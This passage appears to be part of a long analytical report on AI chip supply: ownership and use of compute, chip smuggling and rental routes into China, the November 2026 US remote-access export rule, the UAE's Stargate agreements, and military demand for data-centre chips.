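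Those salaries are a fixed cost, so only very large buyers can benefit from developing their own chips. Suppose a new generation costs $2 billion to develop and saves $10,000 per chip. The company would break even after 200,000 chips. Broadcom ships that many TPUs in about three weeks, but a company that needs 20,000 chips would lose $1.8 billion. Smaller buyers can still gain from the competition. SemiAnalysis argues that customers benefit from TPUs even before using any, presumably because Nvidia has to offer better prices to customers who could credibly switch.

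A company that designs its own chip can also tailor it to its own models. OpenAI, for example, built Jalapeño only for inference. But if a company's designers guess wrong about future models, it may have no other customers for the chip.

A company with its own chip no longer depends on Nvidia to decide how many chips it gets. But it still needs TSMC's factories and the same three memory makers that Nvidia uses, so it competes with Nvidia for their output. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates mentions an analyst's claim that a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

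Google and Amazon design their own AI chips but still need Nvidia's, because many of their cloud customers want to use CUDA. Each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, compared with about 21% for Microsoft, which relies mostly on Nvidia.

### From a release date to an installed stock

Nvidia shipped the A100 in June 2020 and the H100 in late 2022. Since then it has moved to yearly releases, with the H200 and the first Blackwell chips in 2024, the B300 in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. A new design still takes about two years, so in between Nvidia sells an improved version of the current one, usually with more memory. Peddie reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has also sped up, from a new TPU every two years to two in one year.

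A new chip adds very little compute at first. Nvidia shipped about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and 151,000 in the second quarter of 2023. Quarterly shipments reached 791,000, including H200s, in the third quarter of 2024. In the first four quarters, Nvidia shipped only 7% of the 3.6 million H100s and H200s it had delivered by the end of 2024.

The US government's first chip rule, issued in October 2022, was well timed. It kept the full-strength H100 out of China before Nvidia had made more than a few thousand. A rule issued two years later would have had to deal with millions of chips already in use around the world.

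Nvidia's production now grows faster after each release. The company shipped about 200,000 Blackwell chips in their first quarter, more than thirty times the H100's first-quarter total. By the following quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. Rubin may take longer to become a significant share of sales. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, though by that autumn it had recently started shipping the chips.

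Older chips remain useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A buyer who gets a chip 18 months late can still train competitive models on it, but has less time to do so.

### What an 18-month delay costs

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubles every nine months. Suppose one buyer is always 18 months behind another and buys today what the leader bought a year and a half ago. Eighteen months is two doublings, so the later buyer adds a quarter as much compute at any date. The general formula is

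compute added, as a share of the leader's = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time).

The share stays at a quarter as long as the delay and the growth rate don't change, but the absolute gap between the two buyers doubles every nine months.

This calculation assumes that the buyer's whole programme runs late, including the number of chips it buys. Export rules often delay only access to newer designs. Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and the rest of the growth in compute comes from buying more chips. A buyer limited to 18-month-old designs would add about half as much compute as the leader if it bought the same number of chips. If it spent the same amount of money, it would add about two thirds as much, because computation per dollar doubles only every two and a half years.

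| Delay | Whole programme late | Same number of older chips | Same spending on older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 79% | 87% |
| 12 months | 40% | 63% | 76% |
| 18 months | 25% | 49% | 66% |
| 36 months | 6% | 24% | 44% |

A government that wants to hold a rival to a quarter of its own compute would have to limit the number of chips the rival can buy as well as their quality, as the January 2026 rule for the H200 does, or keep the rival about three years behind in chip design.

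The buyer's existing chips also reduce the effect. If two buyers have equal stocks that have been doubling every nine months, and one starts adding only a quarter as much as the other, its stock is still 63% of the other's after nine months and 44% after 18. The share approaches 25% only after several years.

The effect of a delay in getting new chips depends on how fast capacity is growing. In 2023 new capacity grew about sixfold, and at that pace a buyer 18 months behind would have added 7% as much as the leader. If growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months, the buyer would add half as much as the leader. A delayed buyer can also narrow the gap by spending more than the leader or renting newer chips from a cloud company, if the rules allow it.

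A delay may matter more for inference than these figures indicate. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agentic capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Newer machines join dozens of chips closely enough to serve one large model together, which probably explains much of the difference. If 4.6-fold annual growth continued, a buyer 18 months behind would have about a tenth of the leader's agentic inference capacity, but one year of data is weak evidence of a trend.

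### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips among their owners. The figures below for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and for everyone else, are what remains after subtracting the other owners:

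| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 7 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | nearly 5 million | 24% |

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The five American companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. These companies had large, profitable businesses to pay for the chips, and some had uses for them before chatbots became popular. In mid-2025, Meta was still using roughly half its AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

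The stock has probably doubled since. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments of 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales followed the nine-month trend, chipmakers shipped another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Google's TPUs kept pace, rising from 976,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million over the same period. Most of the last increase came from volume, as Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter, while the average chip was about 20% faster.

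The companies that own the chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest AI developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
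| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 38% of the running total, assuming installation takes three months. Google owns nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, but its laboratory may have less to work with than OpenAI, because about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the world total is growing. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years.

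### How reliable the estimates are

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue. For Nvidia, it divides each quarter's AI computing revenue among the chip models on sale, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. $10 billion of H100 revenue would mean 400,000 chips at $25,000 each, or about 310,000 at $32,000. A good check on this method is Nvidia's statement that it had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

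The TPU estimates are less direct. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, calculates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's margin to get a price. In January 2026 it revised its assumptions about margins and about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total computing power by 36%. Two months later, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking account of figures from Amazon.

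The 90% ranges for most of the individual chip estimates span a factor of about two. Google's TPUs, for instance, could amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Errors of that size could change the order of the developers in the second table, where OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's ranges overlap almost completely, but they could not plausibly close the gap between American and Chinese companies.

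### What the US government gains

The largest owners of AI compute are private companies, and each probably has more than almost any government. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in 8-bit speed. Google has more than a hundred times as much compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

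The US government's main advantage is legal reach. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where courts and regulators can act on it. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD are also American, so the Commerce Department can change what buyers abroad may purchase by writing to a few companies, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip. Concentrated ownership also makes rules easier to enforce, because a reporting requirement on just five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute.

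The government also taxes these companies, but the chip boom has reduced what it collects for now. Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, so most of the tax revenue will come later, if the investments pay off. Google expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, mostly in AI data centres and model development. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' combined investment would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

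Government agencies, including the armed forces, can buy computing services from these companies, but they don't own the chips, and an ordinary contract doesn't put them ahead of other customers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of SpaceXAI's data centres and part of another. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of that year. An agency that suddenly needed that much capacity would have to outbid Anthropic or wait for someone to build more.

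The Defense Production Act of 1950 has allowed US presidents to make companies fill defence orders before others. Using it to claim a large share of the country's AI compute would disrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use, and the companies could challenge the order in court. Such an order would be easier to justify in a war than in a long peacetime competition, when the companies decide from day to day who uses the chips.

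## Chips in third countries: South-East Asia, the Gulf and the US rule of November 2026

More than a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to countries outside the United States. Until recently, companies in some of those countries, such as Malaysia, could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. Chinese companies have used those countries to get chips that Nvidia may not sell to China. Smugglers carry some into China, and data centres abroad rent others to Chinese companies over the internet. Together these routes probably supply about half of China's AI compute. In November 2026 the US government restricted these rentals, most of which had been legal. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead got its chips by negotiating with Washington.

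### How chips leave the legal trade

Chip smuggling usually begins with a company in a country where Nvidia's chips are freely available. The company buys servers, supposedly for its own use, and resells them through brokers to a buyer in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers there advertise openly and some have talked to journalists.

The largest known criminal case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which allegedly sent most of it on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025, but gives no specific figure for other months. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint says that when a US export officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the front company presented dummy servers.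 The case is still in court.

Much smaller flows appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that analyses trade and company data, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in total through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

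### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving the legal trade and the other on smuggled chips reaching buyers in China.

For its estimate from the export side, Epoch AI listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

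The uncertainty in the smuggling estimate comes mostly from the share of smuggled chips that is detected, for which there is very little evidence. Suppose that chips equal to 150,000 H100s out of the alleged total actually arrived. If that was 10% of the trade, smugglers moved the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If it was 25%, they moved 600,000, and if it was 80%, fewer than 190,000. These figures nearly span the method's full 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which has a median of 530,000. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90% of the alleged compute.

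At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The upper sales figure is almost sixty times the lower one, so this method is even less precise. After adjusting for chips that bypass the dealers, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

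Averaging the two results narrows the range, but this is justified only if their errors are independent. The errors are partly shared, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and both methods rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents using a similar simulation. About half of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000. The rest comes from the types of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older chips.

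Customs records provide a partial check on Epoch AI's range. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's prices. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large makes totals near the bottom of the range seem less likely.

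Smuggling also seems to increase when the rules tighten. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when the US was blocking the H20. The US had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, including one for all of South-East Asia. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and Mint reports that it could rise to 65 a year later if Congress funds the extra posts.

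### Renting in Malaysia and Singapore

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad without taking possession of them. It sends its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and gets back a trained model or a model's answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside its regulations, because nobody ships anything to the user.

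Malaysia became the main hub. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres there and in neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance rents compute from Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company that had about $2.5 billion worth of hardware at the start of 2026. ByteDance also uses a large cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, in southern Malaysia. That cluster is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute.

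Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs despite the distance. During training, the chips constantly exchange data inside the data centre, and their distance from the engineers hardly matters. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, because of the delay in sending data so far, but Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter to the Commerce Department, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. Rules on sending Chinese users' data out of China are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

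The Biden administration had tried to regulate where such clusters could be built. In January 2025, days before the administration left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers with different licensing requirements for advanced chips and also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. American allies and Nvidia objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

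Two months later, US officials drafted a narrower rule for Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Malaysia meanwhile began requiring permits for high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving the country, Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. The permits addressed smuggling, but not Chinese customers' use of chips that stayed in Malaysia.

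Some of the American inaction may have been deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that leaving the cloud open to Chinese companies let the US government see what they were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and preserved a threat for later use. For the US, renting out chips has an advantage over selling them because the provider can cut off the user's access.

### What is known about Megaspeed

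The case of Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion* traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business with state-backed investors, which set up an offshore unit in Singapore in 2023. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. It rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, a practice that was generally legal.

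Some of the chips allegedly went to China. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes those 50,000, with the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but such ties would not by themselves show that the company moved any chips there.

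MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the US government's account of the investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but in October it was still publicly denying that the company had any Chinese ties. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

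The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about her, and China called the accusation groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that other departments had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months and that Commerce had not acted, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

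On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). They now need a licence for any American export and are unlikely to get one. The listing is an administrative decision and does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law. The company says it complies with US export controls and that there is no evidence it shipped advanced chips to China illegally.

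### China's compute by channel

ChinaTalk estimated all four channels through which Chinese companies get compute. Epoch AI counted chips inside China, and the Institute for Progress published shares for 2026, which Mint reports. The Institute's figure for legal and domestic chips is what remains after subtracting the other channels.

| Channel | ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Institute for Progress, 2026 |
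|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 (16%) | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Made in China | 904,000 (32%) | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Legal and domestic combined | 1.36 million (48%) | about 1.1 million | 54% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (16%) | 660,000 | 22% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (36%) | not counted | 24% |
| Total | 2.8 million | about 1.8 million | 100% |

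ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million includes rented chips, which Epoch AI's total of 1.8 million leaves out. Without them, ChinaTalk's total is also 1.8 million, but the breakdown differs. Epoch AI counts more smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts more domestic ones, perhaps because it includes about 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon.

Epoch AI puts the smuggled share of China's compute at roughly a third, while the Institute for Progress puts it at 22%. The estimates differ because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100-equivalents to that total lowers the smuggled share to about 24%.

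The estimates of rented compute are harder to reconcile. If China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and rents 24% of its total, it rents about 570,000. That is just below ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk based its range on guesses about individual data centres and a multiplier for the ones it had not found, so 570,000 could well be right. The Institute's shares are also for a later period, when Chinese companies were making more chips and had received some H200s under US licences.

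A second ChinaTalk author checked the total by working backwards from the compute that China's models would need, and also got about 2.8 million. As another check, a reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit speed, which is close to both estimates of what is inside China, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit speed.

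A Chinese total of 2.8 million would be about 14% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Between 46% and 52% of that Chinese total would come from smuggling and renting, which US rules on direct sales do not cover.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The new rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which no one had ever enforced.

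The main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

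An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the round figure of 750. For Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 56,000, the limit is 214 chips, so three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would exceed it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could have exported more than twice as much computing power as this limit in a low-volume order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

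With 750 H100s at 40% utilisation, a developer could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 in nearly five months, but the leading models of 2026 require far more computation. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that pool their work, so a customer cannot get a bigger cluster by splitting it across connected sites. Inference doesn't need such a large cluster, so a company can answer users from many separate sites. It may be able to keep each site below the limit, depending on which sites BIS decides are linked.

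The rule also applies to chips that buyers installed long ago. If a data centre starts selling capacity above the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them.

Exporters must find out who uses the chips and obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers indirect service, such as when a non-Chinese customer trains a model for a Chinese company.

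Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that they will be diverted to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on what they ship. These companies are still subject to the limit on Chinese customers, so Oracle would need a licence to rent ByteDance more than 12 million TPP in Johor. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites earlier reports that data centres run by American companies would be exempt from the limit if they blocked users in embargoed countries, but WilmerHale found no general exception for them in the final text.

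A data centre may exceed the limit to run commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports it. This exemption could cover a lot of chips, since social media services such as ByteDance's TikTok depend on these systems. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and a system loses the exemption once it generates anything new. Someone would have to check how the chips are used, and BIS has few people to do that.

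BIS also tightened the conditions for foundries. Huawei had evaded the earlier conditions by ordering from TSMC through intermediaries. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. To qualify as authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from one of two groups of mostly allied countries. Holland & Knight says this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

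### Whether BIS had the authority

The law behind US export controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip that stays in its rack does not obviously count as any of these, and BIS said in earlier guidance that it did not.

BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this power. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the House of Representatives has passed the bill but the Senate has not. A court could reasonably ask why BIS supported a new law if it already had the authority. WilmerHale also notes that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence without identifying the prohibition the licence would lift.

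Parts of the rule have a stronger legal basis. BIS can clearly require a licence to ship a chip to Malaysia, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that it can attach conditions on remote use to the licence. So even if a court struck down the controls on chips already installed, BIS could still restrict the use of new ones. At current rates of growth, new chips would make up most of the region's compute within a year or so.

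BIS also now says that an older rule, which required a licence for exports "for" a Chinese company, always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the compute. Companies could therefore be held responsible for what they did before November, and BIS advises those that broke the rule to report themselves. Many operators had built data centres around a single Chinese customer, believing this was legal.

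Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. Selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to stop the company from renting capacity to Chinese customers. The rule could push some of these customers towards American data centres, where the US government can at least see more of what they do.

### Early effects in South-East Asia

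Chinese companies had tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule appeared. Afterwards, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier and gave up its deposit. Aolani wants at least 70% of its customers to be American companies by mid-2027. According to Mint, some operators already had contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if US rules changed, which makes it easier for American companies to take over the chips.

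If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, their total compute would fall by 24% according to the Institute for Progress' figures, or 36% according to ChinaTalk's. For a stock that doubles every nine months, that equals three and a half to six months of growth. The actual loss should be smaller, because recommender systems are exempt, BIS may grant some licences, and companies can stay under the limit by using separate sites. But the rented chips include Blackwells, which Chinese companies cannot legally replace at home.

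They may replace some illegally. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. That would be the worst result for the US, since chips can be inspected in Malaysia but not in China. The rise in smuggling during the H20 ban suggests the risk is real. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to take necessary measures. BIS has warned that if countries tolerate evasion, it could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations.

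### The United Arab Emirates: capability by agreement

The UAE wanted the same chips as the Chinese companies in Malaysia, but it had a military partnership with the United States and money to invest there. In May 2025 the UAE and US governments agreed on a campus near Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce described it in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

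G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. G42 pays for the buildings, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025).

The chips took longer to arrive than the announcement suggested. The US government issued the first export licences only around early October 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. It approved further exports in November, and the Emirati embassy in Washington announced the first deliveries in May 2026. By August 2026 the builder, Khazna, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand over capacity that year, according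 to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as due before the end of the year and everything beyond the first gigawatt as only planned.

The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate of how many chips 200 megawatts could run. A server rack with 72 of Nvidia's B300-generation chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so the site could power

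200,000 ÷ 140 × 72 ≈ 100,000 chips,

or somewhat fewer once cooling takes its share. In 8-bit speed, 100,000 of these chips equal about 230,000 H100s. They could complete a 90-day training run more than twenty times as large as the one in the first section's example.

In July 2026 the US government made further purchases much easier. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. It gives the same permission to eight American companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE. The companies include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Oracle. BIS cited the UAE's support for American military operations against Iran as a reason for the change, and the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States.

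G42, the UAE's most important AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 received the same right, but only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again, and their chip supply will depend on the Commerce Department renewing its approval. The November rule kept the licence requirement for every other buyer in the UAE.

In return, the UAE gets early use of American AI. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and companies on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds may invest in OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Public sources do not show how much of Stargate's capacity Emirati users will get and how much OpenAI will use for customers elsewhere.

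### Who can cut the UAE off

Several parties could interrupt the UAE's access. BIS can remove a company from its approved list or let the company's approval lapse. OpenAI and Oracle control the day-to-day operation of Stargate, and the US government has legal power over both. The government can also block access to the models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that allied governments lost access without warning.

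Iran is a more direct threat. In March 2026 its strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later its military named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was breaking up the five-gigawatt plan into smaller sites with air defences and some underground facilities. Separate sites are harder to destroy but need more power connections and are worse for large training runs.

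The UAE could partly protect itself by buying chips for its own government and running open-weight models on them. No foreign company could then withdraw the model or switch off the service. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller countries can realistically control inference in this way, but that almost none of them can train leading models. They cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the compute behind the most advanced models.

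China, which started its national chip fund in 2014, chose to build its own chips, at much greater cost. The UAE's first 100,000 chips would have about a quarter of the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate of Huawei's output that year, from the Institute for Progress, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. On that estimate, one Emirati site could match more than half of Huawei's annual output, and possibly all of it, about a year and a half after the UAE's agreement with Washington.

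The US government cannot take away Huawei Ascend chips that a Chinese company has already installed. US controls limit how many more Huawei can make and how good they are, but Huawei would keep making some even under stricter controls. The UAE, by contrast, has no chip production of its own. If the US stopped deliveries but left the installed chips running, the UAE's share of the world's compute would fall to about a quarter of its previous level within 18 months, assuming the world total kept doubling every nine months.

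## Chinese and American armed forces as users of data-centre chips

The US government lets the UAE's armed forces import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it tries to keep those chips from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA units have asked for the chips anyway in hundreds of procurement records, usually a few at a time. They also use models that Chinese companies trained on Nvidia chips, and those models probably help them more than the chips they buy themselves. American forces also rely on commercial companies' models, and used them in the war on Iran in 2026.

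### What the PLA wants AI for

Armed forces use data-centre chips to develop weapons and to run systems that process a lot of data, such as targeting systems. They don't put them in missiles. Isaac Harris, whose group advises national security officials on AI, called that idea "a complete waste of money" in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a Bloomberg story. (Drones carry much smaller computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.)

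The PLA's tenders are the most detailed public evidence of what it wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to identify objects in sonar data, generate deepfakes or recognise faces at military bases.

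The PLA probably publishes these requests to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. Most of the requests have small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA seems to be trying out ideas. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

A unit that wants such a system needs a model and chips to run it on. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe two ways American chips can help. The unit can buy or rent the chips itself, or it can use a model that a civilian company trained on them. In the second case, the unit benefits from American chips even if it runs the model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

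### Orders for a few chips at a time

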